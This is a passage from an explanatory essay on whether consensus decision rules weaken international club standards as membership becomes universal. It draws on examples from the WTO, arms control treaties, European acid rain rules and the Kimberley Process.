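# Consensus rules and the dilution of club standards after universal adoption

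## What does it mean to dilute a standard under a consensus rule?

International standards often begin as club standards, rules written by a limited group of willing states, sometimes together with companies. Only later does the group ask the rest of the world to accept them. A common argument holds that universal adoption ruins a standard because bodies open to nearly every state tend to decide by consensus, which gives each reluctant member a veto. On this argument, the standard ends up no stricter than the least willing member will accept. This matters to anyone who wants a small group's rules to bind every state, whether the rules concern conflict diamonds, money laundering or frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). If the argument is right, rules that bind every state are unlikely to be strict.

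### Decision rules

The argument depends on terms that diplomats use loosely, especially "consensus." Consensus is a decision that participants take without a vote because none of them formally objects. *Silence in WTO* (Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki, 2022) explains that a proposal passes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) if no member present at the meeting formally objects, and that although the WTO's founding agreement provides for votes, members have in practice decided only by consensus.

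Unanimity is stricter than consensus because it requires the positive agreement of every participant. Under the Antarctic Treaty, for example, measures on matters of common interest take effect only once all the contracting parties approve them. This example comes from *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006), which criticizes Arild Underdal's "law" that the least enthusiastic party sets the limit of what states do together. A simple majority is more than half of the votes, which is enough in the UN's Economic and Social Council. A qualified majority is a higher threshold, such as the three-quarters of voting members that the International Whaling Commission requires to amend its Schedule of whaling regulations.

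A veto is one participant's power to block a decision alone. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have one under Article 27 of the UN Charter, which requires nine votes for any substantive decision, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" (United Nations, *Chapter V*). In practice, an abstention does not block a decision. Resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a commentary on Council procedure.

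The default outcome is what applies if the participants decide nothing. It can be the absence of any common rule, as when a conference ends without a treaty, or an existing rule that stays in force, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did after its 2022 review conference failed.

### Silence without approval

Consensus and unanimity are different, and either can occur without the other. At the 2018 review of the UN's programme against the illicit trade in small arms, one state objected to the president's request to adopt the final document "by consensus", and the conference then voted for it by 98 to none. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), written by two officials in the UN's disarmament office, counts this as a unanimous vote but not, strictly, as a consensus, because the conference had also voted separately on contested paragraphs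 about ammunition.

The opposite case, consensus without agreement, is routine. According to opinions of UN lawyers collected by the UN's commission on trade law (UNCITRAL 2007), the chair announces an understanding that the meeting wishes to adopt the text. A delegation that wants to stop this must object or ask for a vote, while one that merely has doubts can put them on the record without blocking the text. In 1987, France let the commission recommend a draft convention on international bills of exchange, but had the minutes record its view that the draft's shortcomings would discourage states from joining. When WTO members decide on waivers and new accessions, they even assume that an absent member has no objection. In the bodies that run environmental treaties, the presiding officer judges whether silence amounts to consent, relying on what the treaty portal InforMEA calls a "subjective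 assessment of the sense of the meeting".

Some governments have gone beyond voicing doubts and dissociated themselves from all or part of a text. In July 2025 the United States let a UN working group on the security of information technology adopt its final report, then dissociated itself from four passages, citing their references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals. Russia distanced itself from a global framework on the management of ammunition and later declared that it did not consider itself bound and did not intend to comply. Ebo and Prizeman worry that this encourages an "à la carte" approach to agreements. Dissociation also complicates the argument about vetoes, because a state can escape a rule without changing its wording, and the rule then covers fewer states.

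Breaking a consensus is also different from blocking a decision. In most UN bodies, any member can break a consensus by insisting on a vote, even if the majority would rather not hold one, but that member may then lose the vote. One participant can "hold the others to ransom", a phrase UNCITRAL reports, only where consensus is the sole permitted method. In the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which can decide only by consensus, one state's opposition can be enough to keep talks from starting. The Conference has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

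### How common consensus is

The best count comes from environmental agreements. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from the International Regimes Database, in which researchers coded both the decision rules written in treaties and the rules the parties actually follow.

| Decision rule | Formal rules | Rules in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 443 (27%) | 275 (21%) |
| Consensus | 330 (20%) | 754 (58%) |
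| Qualified majority | 360 (22%) | 104 (8%) |
| Simple majority | 55 (3%) | 15 (1%) |
| Other voting, weighted or unweighted | 47 (3%) | 5 (0%) |
| Right to opt out or file an objection | 166 (10%) | 95 (7%) |
| No decision rule | 233 (14%) | 43 (3%) |
| Total | 1,634 | 1,291 |

Unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the formal rules and 79% of the rules in practice. The rise is entirely in consensus, whose share nearly triples while unanimity's share falls. These are shares of coded entries, and one part of a regime can have several entries, so 79% is not the share of environmental regimes that run on consensus. The table also does not cover security or finance. However, Lockwood Payton (2010) describes a similar gap across international organisations in general, where almost all have voting rules in their charters but many often decide without a vote.

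Much consensus is therefore a habit, which states can drop by calling a vote. The UN General Assembly's economic committee generally works by consensus. Yet in 2025 the Assembly adopted all 41 of that committee's resolutions by recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. Three of them passed by 181 to 1, with the United States against. A lone objector could register its dissent in these votes but could not block the resolutions.

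The habit of consensus still gives objectors some leverage. At the same session, Sweden introduced the Assembly's yearly resolution on humanitarian aid, which had been adopted by consensus for 33 years, and urged two delegations to withdraw their amendments. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, the chief negotiator took the text back. The Assembly's rules would have allowed a vote, but some sponsors value an unbroken record enough to hesitate before calling one.

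### Three ways to weaken a standard

A reluctant state can do its damage at different moments, and the argument about vetoes tends to blur them.

A consensus rule can dilute a standard while states are still writing the text. Dilution here means a loss of content or strictness, compared with the earlier text or a credible alternative, caused by the need to win more states' consent. People usually mean this when they complain of a "lowest common denominator".

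A member can also wait until the standard needs revision and then object. A standard freezes when most members want to change it but the objections of some prevent the change. The NPT review conferences come close to this. Russia blocked consensus on the last day of the 2022 conference over language on Ukraine, and the conference ended without a substantive outcome. The parties' rules allow a two-thirds vote after a 48-hour delay, but they have never adopted a decision this way because most of them think an outcome without consensus would carry little political weight.

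The last opportunity to dilute a standard comes when the other members try to apply it to a member that has broken it. If they don't enforce it, the standard stays strict on paper but has no effect on that member. Under an ordinary consensus rule, the accused member could block the finding against it simply by objecting. The WTO's founders therefore reversed the default for three steps in a trade dispute: setting up a panel of adjudicators, adopting its report and authorising retaliation. Each step goes ahead unless every member present agrees to stop it. Because the member that brought the complaint would also have to agree, a losing party can hardly ever prevent adoption. Consensus remains the formal rule, but a holdout (a state that refuses consent to a decision most others support) can no longer block these steps.

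### A test for dilution

Calling a standard diluted is a claim about causes, and four questions help to check it. What was the earlier text or the credible alternative? Who objected? Did the decision rule give the objection its force? Did the membership grow before the objection came?

A consensus rule dilutes a standard only if the result is weaker than a version that states might really have adopted. Governments first envisaged the 2001 UN conference on small arms as a negotiation of a binding instrument. They ended up adopting a set of political commitments by consensus. This was certainly less than planned, but it counts as dilution only if a binding version had a serious chance and failed because governments sought consensus.

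Objectors are hard to identify under a consensus rule. Ebo and Prizeman point out that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that speaks up, so opposition looks isolated even when a wider group shares it. The number of formal objections is therefore only a minimum estimate of how many states are opposed.

The Arms Trade Treaty shows why the decision rule should be treated as a separate question. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text at a conference that could act only by consensus. Some delegations suggested that overwhelming support amounted to consensus, but the president ruled that it did not. The rule prevented the conference from adopting the treaty, but supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators may have softened earlier drafts while they still hoped to satisfy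 everyone, but the final vote doesn't show whether they did.

States also make concessions for reasons unrelated to the decision rule. Negotiators have reason to make concessions to a pivotal state, one without which an agreement cannot achieve its purpose, even when they could outvote it. In 2017 supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons adopted their treaty by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. No nuclear-weapon state took part in the negotiations. If the drafters had weakened the ban to bring those states in, they would have done so because of the states' arsenals, since none of them could veto the text.

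Under a consensus rule, a founding member can block a change as easily as a newcomer can. If an original member's objection weakened the standard, extending it to other countries was not the cause, so the case is evidence against consensus but not against universal adoption.

Even a clear change in wording may not be a loss. Hovi and Sprinz call one programme more ambitious than another if it involves more parties, more issues, stricter regulation or more supranational authority, other things being equal. Other things are seldom equal in real drafting, and they concede that when one version covers more issues and another regulates fewer issues more strictly, it may be far from clear which entails more cooperation. The same difficulty arises in weighing depth (how much a rule demands of its members) against breadth (how many states it covers). A text that drops a reporting duty and gains fifty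 parties has lost depth. If drafters dropped the duty to win those parties, "dilution" is the right word, although the bargain may still have been worthwhile.

### Routes to universal adoption

A club standard can reach nearly every state in several ways, and they differ in whom they give a say.

- With open membership, the founders let other states join the body or treaty that holds the standard, as in the Kimberley Process for rough diamonds, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
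- With a binding Security Council decision, fifteen states can impose a duty on all UN members, as the Council did in Resolution 1540 (2004) on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups.
- With a General Assembly resolution, such as those on AI, all 193 members can take part in the decision, but the result is generally only a recommendation.
- With the evaluation of non-members, a club judges outsiders against its standard and puts pressure on those that fall short, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does with controls on money laundering and terrorist financing.

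Of these routes, only open membership gives newcomers a seat in the body that will later amend the standard, so the argument about vetoes applies most directly to it. The Security Council can bind reluctant states that have no vote in the decision, provided no permanent member objects. In the General Assembly, every reluctant state has a vote but none has a veto. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* reports that the Assembly passed a contested climate resolution in May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Such a vote spares the sponsors from making concessions to the last eight states, but UN lawyers hold that it gives the resolution no more or less legal force than adoption by consensus would. Evaluation applies pressure outside the club's meetings, because a government that never joined and cannot vote on the rules may still have to explain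 a bad assessment to foreign banks.

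## Why would admitting reluctant states lower a standard?

### Underdal's law

The usual explanation is the "law of the least ambitious program", which the political scientist Arild Underdal set out in a 1980 book on how governments managed fish stocks in the north-east Atlantic. He wrote that where an arrangement needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they judge it only on its own merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to ...".

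Hovi and Sprinz trace the law to three assumptions. A decision needs the consent of every state it would bind. States are rational, meaning they choose their positions by the consequences they expect. Each state also cares only about its own payoff, not about what other states gain or lose. A state that expects to lose from a strict rule will therefore refuse it, however much the others would gain. To get its consent, the others must relax the rule until the reluctant state is no worse off with it than without it.

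The phrase about judging a rule on its own merits also matters because it excludes bargains. A reluctant state might accept a rule it dislikes if supporters could offer money or a concession in an unrelated negotiation. Underdal knew that governments make such offers, and that they also persuade and threaten each other, but he thought opponents of new measures would still keep the advantage in most cases.

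In 1998 he narrowed the law to pivotal states, since a state that refuses to take part cannot always stop the rest from going ahead. Hovi and Sprinz cite the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. The change matters a great deal for a club that wants to expand, because the club has to satisfy only the least willing of the states it cannot do without, and that state may be much more willing than the most reluctant government in the world.

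Going ahead does not guarantee success, however. Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, applies Underdal's law to two decades of climate talks among states with "wildly different preferences". In his account, governments watered down the framework convention to suit the least ambitious of them. They narrowed the group for Kyoto, but most of the growth in emissions came from the countries they had left out. At Copenhagen they reached deadlock. Victor calls his essay a "thinkpiece", and he does not compare the convention with a stronger text that governments might have adopted. The case is therefore consistent with Underdal's law but does not show that governments diluted the convention.

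### Eleven states

Suppose eleven states negotiate a common rule whose strictness can range from 0 (no obligation) to 100. The most willing state prefers 100, the next 90, and so on down to the last, which prefers 0. No state will consent to a rule stricter than it prefers.

The five most willing states form a club. They get a rule of 60 by consensus, because the fifth member objects to anything stricter. A majority vote would give them 80, the level the median member prefers, because three of the five would vote against any stricter rule and three would vote against any weaker one. The club then admits the other states in order of willingness and renegotiates the rule each time.

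| Members | Rule by consensus | Rule by majority |
|---|---|---|
| Five most willing | 60 | 80 |
| Seven most willing | 40 | 70 |
| Nine most willing | 20 | 60 |
| All eleven | 0 | 50 |

Admitting states that want a weaker standard lowers it even under majority voting, because each newcomer shifts the median. The club loses 30 points under majority voting and 60 under consensus, so the veto explains only part of the difference between the club's old rule and the weaker universal one.

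A weaker rule may still be worth having if it covers more states. A crude measure of total regulation is the strictness of the rule multiplied by the number of states under it. Under majority voting, this total rises from 400 for the club to 550 for all eleven states, while under consensus it falls from 300 to zero. But the comparison favors majority voting because it assumes that outvoted states obey. Five of the eleven would be under a stricter rule than they were ready to accept, and they might ignore it or leave.

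The example also shows that, under Underdal's law, adding members doesn't by itself lower the standard. The club's consensus rule would stay where it was if a hundred new members all preferred 60 or more, but a single newcomer at 0 would reduce it to 0. If that one state isn't pivotal, the other ten can agree on 10 without it.

### Newcomers and existing rules

The eleven states start each negotiation with nothing in force, so two other theories better describe a club that has already adopted a standard.

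*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines veto players as the individual or collective actors whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In a national political system, a veto player could be a president or a chamber of parliament. A change is possible only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, so adding a player can shrink the set of possible changes or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

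The eleven states can illustrate this with one change. Suppose that a rule of 40 is already in force, that it stays in force unless all members agree to change it, and that each state now prefers whichever rule is closer to its own ideal. The five founders would all accept any level between 40 and 80, where the upper limit is 80 because the founder that prefers 60 likes 80 and 40 equally. If they admit the state that prefers 50, the range shrinks to levels between 40 and 60. If they then admit the state that prefers 40, no change is possible. A newcomer that preferred 70 would not have narrowed the range, which is why Tsebelis, in *Veto Players*, treats the distance between the players, as well as their number, as a source of what he calls policy stability.

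Even the state that prefers 0 cannot bring the rule below 40, because the founders have vetoes too. Underdal's law would put the outcome for all eleven at 0, because it assumes that there is no common rule unless the states agree on one. Here a rule is already in place, so the outcome is 40.

Fritz Scharpf used the "joint decision trap" (1988) to explain why both the West German federation and the European Community made poor policy. In both, central decisions depended directly on the agreement of the member governments, which had to be unanimous or nearly so. Existing policies tend to fit less well as circumstances change, yet under unanimity a policy survives as long as one member still prefers it. Hovi and Sprinz also cite Scharpf's point that the members may meanwhile have lost the ability to act alone.

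Tsebelis's and Scharpf's theories therefore predict that the status quo will persist, whether it is strict or weak. Underdal's law predicts that states will adopt the weakest program on offer, which explains dilution during drafting. If a reluctant state joins after the founders have adopted a strict rule, and that rule stays in force until everyone agrees to change it, the new member is more likely to freeze the standard than to lower it.

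### Starting with the willing

If it matters so much when a state gains a say, founders can try to control the timing. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom advised governments to begin with the states most committed to cooperation and admit others later, as their preferences move closer to those of the members.

In their model, an organisation sets a single level of cooperation for all its members, determined by their preferences. Inviting every state at the outset lets the least cooperative ones influence the starting level and every later attempt to raise it. Founders who begin with a committed group can set a deeper level first, then admit each outsider once its preferences are close enough to the existing level that its arrival no longer lowers it. Membership grows, and the organisation loses less depth than if it had admitted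 everyone at once.

In the eleven-state example, the five founders would adopt 60 by consensus and leave out the state that prefers 50. That state's firms might later adapt to the rule to trade with the club, and its government might come to prefer 60 as well. It could then join without the founders having to lower the standard. If each remaining state followed in turn, all eleven would end up under a rule of 60, rather than the 0 they would have adopted if all had negotiated together at the start.

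This argument depends on states' preferences changing. If a pivotal state never changes its mind, the founders must choose, as Kyoto's supporters had to, between a weaker rule and a group too small to solve the problem. Founders also need to be able to distinguish a real change of preference from a promise made to gain admission. Michael Gilligan has questioned the model's starting assumption, because members of many agreements can take on different levels of obligation.

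Victor sees a similar gradual path in world trade. He writes that governments began in the 1940s with simple agreements that suited their own interests, then took on harder problems as they gained confidence. He calls the resulting system highly effective. Researchers have also measured how a trade institution's effects changed as its membership grew, and their results are less favorable than his assessment.

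### The GATT and the WTO

In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, a conference draft, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) studied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began operating in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. Both institutions made decisions by consensus. The draft's hypothesis is that each did less to promote trade between its members as more states joined.

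The researchers used a gravity model, a standard tool that estimates how much two countries would be expected to trade, given such things as their size and the distance between them. They then asked whether joint membership went with more trade than that. Their main dataset covers one country's imports from another in each year from 1948 to 2012, with 681,086 observations. They controlled for lasting features of each pair of countries, for each importer's and each exporter's circumstances in each year, and for smaller preferential trade agreements. Finally they let the effect of joint membership vary with the number of members. For the GATT, the estimated effect on the logarithm of imports is

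effect = 0.33 − 0.06 × ln(number of members).

The effect is about 0.18, or roughly 20 per cent more trade, with the ten members the researchers count for 1948. It stops being statistically significant at around 60 members, which the GATT reached in about 1964. For the WTO, they report an effect of 0.39, or nearly 50 per cent more trade, with 98 members in 1995. The effect was no longer significant by 2005, when the WTO had about 148 members.

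These estimates are less certain than they look, and they depend on the method. The estimate of the GATT's decline, −0.06, has a standard error of 0.05, so the true value could easily be zero. When the researchers used only the GATT years, they found a steeper decline of −0.10 with the same standard error, which makes it borderline statistically significant. The evidence for the WTO is stronger, but the coefficients in the draft imply a starting effect nearer 0.65 than the reported 0.39. The effect declines with either starting figure.

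| Method | Observations | GATT | WTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 681,086 | 0.18 at its smallest; not significant above about 60 members | 0.39 at its smallest; not significant at about 148 members |
| Poisson model, which keeps pairs with no trade | 1,039,979 | No significant effect at any size | Significant only below about 125 members |
| Older dataset (1946–2004), with informal participants and fewer controls | 381,656 | 0.81 at its smallest; declines but stays significant | Not significant at about 134 members |

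The WTO's effect fades in all three models, but the GATT's fades clearly only in the model with the fewest controls. The WTO also had the larger average effect in the main model (0.14 against 0.07), although it started with almost ten times as many members. That fits poorly with a simple account in which more members mean a weaker effect. Bearce and colleagues attribute the WTO's larger effect to the negotiating round that created it, which the United States and the European Community forced to a conclusion by what another scholar, Richard Steinberg, called the "raw use of power".

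The study measures effects on trade, which can fall while the text of the rules gets stricter. That is roughly what happened here, as successive rounds extended the rules and the WTO added agreements on services and intellectual property. The researchers suggest that the consensus practice did harm by keeping members from agreeing to ban other forms of protection, so governments could replace tariffs with barriers that the rules did not cover. Under the GATT, it also let the losing side block a ruling. Research that they cite found that defendants complied fully with only two-fifths of the rulings against them. These are cases of freezing and non-enforcement more than of dilution.

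The study also cannot separate the effect of numbers from the effect of who joined late. The member count is a single figure for each year, the same for every pair of members, and it rose in most years while the character of the membership was changing. One observer in 1983 contrasted the 88 members of his day with the 24 "mostly like-minded governments" that had drawn up the GATT in 1947. Each new veto may have made bargaining and enforcement harder for everybody. Late joiners may also have gained less from membership, which would lower the average even if trade among the founders never suffered. The controls for each country's circumstances do not settle this, because they capture how much a country trades in a given year, not how much membership adds to its trade with a particular partner. A better test would check whether membership added less to the founders' trade with one another as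 more countries joined, as it would if extra vetoes were the cause.

Even that test would not isolate the effect of the consensus practice, because both institutions kept it throughout and the study has no majority-voting body to compare them with. The United States, an original member of the GATT, also contributed a good deal to the WTO's recent troubles. It used the consensus requirement to block appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, and by December 2019 only one judge remained of the three needed to hear a case. Goldstein and Sykes trace American frustration to the WTO's rigid rules, including the consensus requirement and the demand that members accept each negotiated package whole. They also blame the Appellate Body for in effect treating its past rulings as binding.

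## When does the argument fail?

In the eleven-state example, admitting every state lowered the consensus rule from 60 to 0. That result required several conditions at once. There was no common rule unless all eleven states agreed on one, and every state had to accept the same level. Nobody could pay a reluctant state, wear it down or go ahead without it, and a small state's objection counted as much as a large one's. Many real negotiations lack at least one of these conditions, and a strict rule may then survive.

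### A rule that stays in force

The argument fails if the founders' rule of 60 stays in force until all eleven members agree to change it. Any founder can then veto a weaker rule and any newcomer can veto a stricter one, so the standard stays at 60 after the club expands.

Hovi and Sprinz illustrate this with the economic sanctions that the Security Council imposed on Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Any permanent member could have vetoed the sanctions. Once they were in force, lifting them took nine votes and no veto, so no sceptic could end them alone, but any permanent member that supported them could keep them in place.

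A milder version occurs without vetoes. Under the convention on trade in endangered species (CITES), banning trade in a species takes two-thirds of the votes, and so does removing the ban. If 150 parties vote, supporters need 100 votes to impose a ban but only 51 to keep one.

Unanimity has even protected strict rules from large states. The European Court of Justice had established that governments could be held liable for breaking Community law. In 1996 and 1997, a group of European governments led by the United Kingdom tried to limit that liability, which required a treaty amendment and hence the consent of every member. The proposals failed, and Hovi and Sprinz attribute the failure to the unanimity requirement.

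This protection depends on the rule having no end date. If the Iraq sanctions had needed periodic renewal, one veto would have ended them. It also depends on members having a lot to lose by leaving, since a state that can leave with little loss can demand a weaker rule in return for staying. Finally, it covers only the problems that the existing rule covers. If the eleven states face a new problem outside the rule of 60, the state that prefers 0 can block any rule on it.

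The order of proposals can also matter. Suppose the five founders have a rule of 20 and consider raising it to 60 or 90. All five prefer either proposal to 20, but one prefers 60 to 90. If the chair puts 90 first, that founder can safely object, because the others will then accept 60. If the chair puts 60 first, the keenest founders can object, because that founder will then accept 90 rather than stay at 20. Hovi and Sprinz use a two-member version of this example to show that the most ambitious proposal can win under unanimity. The result holds only if a rejected proposal cannot be reintroduced, which diplomats can rarely guarantee.

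### Different levels for different states

The collapse from 60 to 0 also required every state to accept the same level. If each of the eleven states instead commits to the level it prefers, the founders take on 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60, and the newcomers 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. Total regulation rises from 400 to 550 as the six join, and no founder has to do less.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, went further. He argued that bringing in a reluctant state can lead the willing ones to do more. In his model, states bargain over something harmful, such as pollution. Each state *i* chooses an amount *x*ᵢ, and its welfare is

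*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − Σ *x*ⱼ²,

where *z*ᵢ is the amount it would choose on its own and the sum runs over all the other states. A state therefore loses when it departs from its own preferred amount and also when others pollute. It will cut its own pollution somewhat if the others cut theirs.

A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that names the members and sets a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty that round, and another randomly chosen state makes a proposal. Members punish cheating by returning to their old levels for a set number of rounds. The proposer must therefore offer each state at least what it could expect from waiting for a different proposal, and enough to deter cheating.

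Gilligan worked through a case with five states. If left alone, four would each pollute 1 unit and a more reluctant one would pollute 2, for a total of 6.

| Pollution | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the reluctant state |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| Each of the three other willing states | 0.11 | 0.333 |
| Reluctant state | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total | 2.182 | 3.465 |

Admitting the reluctant state makes the agreement deeper overall. That state cuts its pollution from 2 to 1.34, which benefits the other members so much that the proposer can ask three of them for much larger cuts without losing their consent. The proposer keeps part of the gain and pollutes slightly more.

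The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is Gilligan's best example. It entered into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. Members did not have to reduce their consumption to the same level, and he reports no dispute over whether a broad membership would make the treaty shallower. He also reports no such dispute over the GATT, which admitted protectionist countries such as India. The GATT example is weaker, because founders can fail to worry about a problem that later turns out to be real.

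The model conveniently assumes that if the reluctant state refuses to join, no one else will go ahead. The state joins only for that reason, because it would be better off outside the treaty, enjoying the others' cuts and making none. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties usually enter into force without every relevant state, which makes staying out more tempting.

Separate levels also make sense only for some problems. They suit pollution, because every tonne a country avoids helps, even if its neighbour avoids less. But a common currency needs a single money supply, and Gilligan accepts that some agreements exist to set a single policy. A ban may need one too, because if ten states prohibit a dangerous product and the eleventh still allows it, production can move there and the other ten may gain very little. Competition creates a related difficulty, since a government that would accept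 100 if its rivals did the same may refuse to go above 40 if they stay at 10.

### Paying or isolating a holdout

Even when every state must meet the same level, the club can pay reluctant states to consent. Suppose it wants all eleven states under a rule of 60, and each reluctant state demands one unit of money for every point by which 60 exceeds its preference. Separate deals with the six newcomers cost 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 + 60, or 210 units. A single offer open to all six must satisfy the most reluctant state, which demands 60 units, so it costs six times 60, or 360 units.

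Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, call the difference, here 150 units, the "member surplus", which goes to states that would have joined for less. Separate deals avoid this surplus but require six negotiations instead of one, so in the example they are cheaper only if each negotiation costs less than 30 units. Thompson and Verdier therefore expect founders to offer most states a uniform and fairly shallow agreement, add individual deals for some of the states that cost more to bring in, and leave out any that cost too much. The nuclear non-proliferation regime has this mixed form, since the United States supplements the treaty with security guarantees to particular countries.

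Leaving a state out works only if it isn't pivotal. If the state that prefers a standard of 0 accounts for half of the activity, the other states have to pay it, persuade it or outlast it.

European governments did some of each when they negotiated limits on acid rain. In December 1983 the European Commission proposed that the Community's large combustion plants, mostly power stations, cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by 60 per cent by 1995. Environment ministers had to agree unanimously. *The Large Combustion Plant Directive* (Ramus 1991) describes how the United Kingdom led the opposition, with support from Luxembourg, Greece and Ireland. The Commission tried to isolate Britain by promising the other three temporary exemptions. When Spain and Portugal joined the Community in 1986, the British government gained two likely allies, and the Commission had to try persuading it instead.

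Later drafts set separate national targets and allowed more time. By June 1988 the United Kingdom was the only state still unable to accept the proposed sulphur targets for existing plants. The environment secretary, Nicholas Ridley, recommended a deal in *Acid Rain* (1988), a letter to the prime minister. He warned that holding out would mean a difficult campaign "with no end in sight", that the Germans, who were chairing the talks, would return to a harder position, and that the Commission could act under an existing directive. The government was also about to privatise the electricity industry, and investors would want to know what pollution controls they would have to pay for. The Chancellor of the Exchequer called Ridley's proposal "a complete nonsense", and an energy minister doubted that the extra cost was justified.

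Ridley's side largely prevailed. Hansard's *Environment Council*, the parliamentary record of the agreement, gives the terms the government accepted. The papers with Ridley's letter contain the forecasts and the German request.

| Cut in British sulphur dioxide emissions from large plants since 1980 | By 1993 | By 1998 | By 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast under existing policy | 21–22% | 39–41% | 45–49% |
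| German request | 26% | 46% | 70% |
| Terms accepted | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The first two targets required almost nothing beyond what officials already expected, and only the 2003 target required a substantial change. Hovi and Sprinz cite the directive as a case in which an isolated government gave way under unanimity. The government did give way, but mainly on a commitment fifteen years away. It also faced pressures besides isolation, since Ridley cited privatisation and stronger scientific evidence of damage.

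The directive is also mixed evidence of dilution. Ramus calls the final text a "watered-down version" of the 1983 proposal. The final text moved the deadline from 1995 to 2003, gave Spain an exemption and let Greece, Ireland and Portugal increase their emissions. But she considers the original proposal politically unfeasible, so it may not have been a credible alternative. Expansion can explain only part of the loss, because the leading opponent was already a member in 1983. The concessions to Spain and Portugal fit the argument about newcomers better, although separate targets meant Germany did not have to relax its own.

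Ramus contrasts the acid rain directive with stricter rules on car exhausts, which ministers could adopt by qualified majority. The comparison supports the view that unanimity weakened the rules for power stations, but car exhausts were easier to regulate. The car rules applied to new models, while many of the directive's costs came from refitting existing plants.

### Whose objection counts

A consensus rule gives every member the same formal power to object. But in trade talks, a country that depends on exports may hesitate to use that power against a government that controls access to a huge market.

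*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) distinguishes two kinds of bargaining in the GATT and the WTO. In law-based bargaining, governments respect the formal equality of members, and the resulting agreements leave every member better off and divide the gains roughly equally. In power-based bargaining, strong states use leverage that the rules do not give them, "invisibly weighting" a process that still ends in consensus. The resulting agreements favor the strong and may leave some members worse off. In Steinberg's account, governments launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining but used power-based bargaining to settle the binding rules that concluded them.

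Strong states can also change the default outcome. When they created the WTO, developing countries could not decline its broader obligations and carry on under the old GATT, so a government that disliked the new package had to compare it with exclusion from the new system.

In the eleven-state example, suppose the states that prefer 80, 90 and 100 hold most of the world's market and will close it to any state that blocks the rule. Suppose also that losing access would hurt each of the others as much as a rule 60 points stricter than it prefers. Even the state that prefers 0 will now let a rule of 60 pass. The decision is a consensus because nobody objects, but the most reluctant state is worse off than it was with no rule.

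The threat fails if the state that prefers 0 has the large market. That state can refuse a strict rule and lose little, and it may use its market to make smaller states accept a weak one. The number of reluctant members is therefore a poor predictor of dilution, because a hundred small objectors may matter less than one with a market, technology or money that the others need.

However, a small state that lets a rule pass because it fears exclusion has little reason to apply the rule carefully once it has secured access. Steinberg's account therefore suggests that powerful states can prevent a rule from being diluted during drafting and still have trouble getting it enforced.

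The argument can become circular, because it is easy to decide after the event that whichever state prevailed must have been powerful. A fair test has to measure power beforehand, for example by each state's share of the relevant market.

### Predictions

These arguments lead to different expectations for clubs that become universal, depending on what their members are deciding and who can stop them.

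| Expected result | Conditions | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | States are still drafting, no common rule applies unless they agree, all must accept the same duty, and a reluctant state is pivotal or powerful | The final text is as strict as the earlier draft or credible alternative, despite that state's objections |
| Freezing | A rule remains in force until members agree to change it, and the others cannot outvote, pay or exclude an objector | Members strengthen the rule although the objector never changes its position |
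| Non-enforcement | Action against a violator needs its own consent or that of an ally, or the others depend on it too much to punish it | Members impose a real penalty on an important violator |
| None of these | Members can outvote objectors, pay them or do without them, or separate levels still achieve the purpose | The rule weakens, freezes or goes unenforced all the same |

One body can fit several rows because it may use different decision rules for different matters. If members can amend a rule by majority but need consensus to act against a violator, the rule may grow steadily stricter while the worst offender ignores it.

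## Why has the Kimberley Process not changed its definition of conflict diamonds?

The Kimberley Process is a scheme through which governments try to keep conflict diamonds out of legal trade. They can change its definition of a conflict diamond only by consensus, and they disagree about whether it should cover violence by governments as well as by rebels. Attempts to widen the definition failed in 2012, 2019 and 2025, so it still has the scope negotiators gave it in 2002. The case is good evidence that consensus can keep members from changing or enforcing a standard, but much weaker evidence that admitting more members dilutes one.

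### Certificates for rough diamonds

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly by selling diamonds. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but the stones kept reaching legitimate dealers, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which puts the Kimberley Process certification scheme into EU law and reprints its founding document. In 2000, the South African government brought diamond-producing states, the industry and campaigners together in the town of Kimberley, according to The Indian Express' *What are 'blood diamonds' and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (2026). Their talks led to the certification scheme, which began in 2003.

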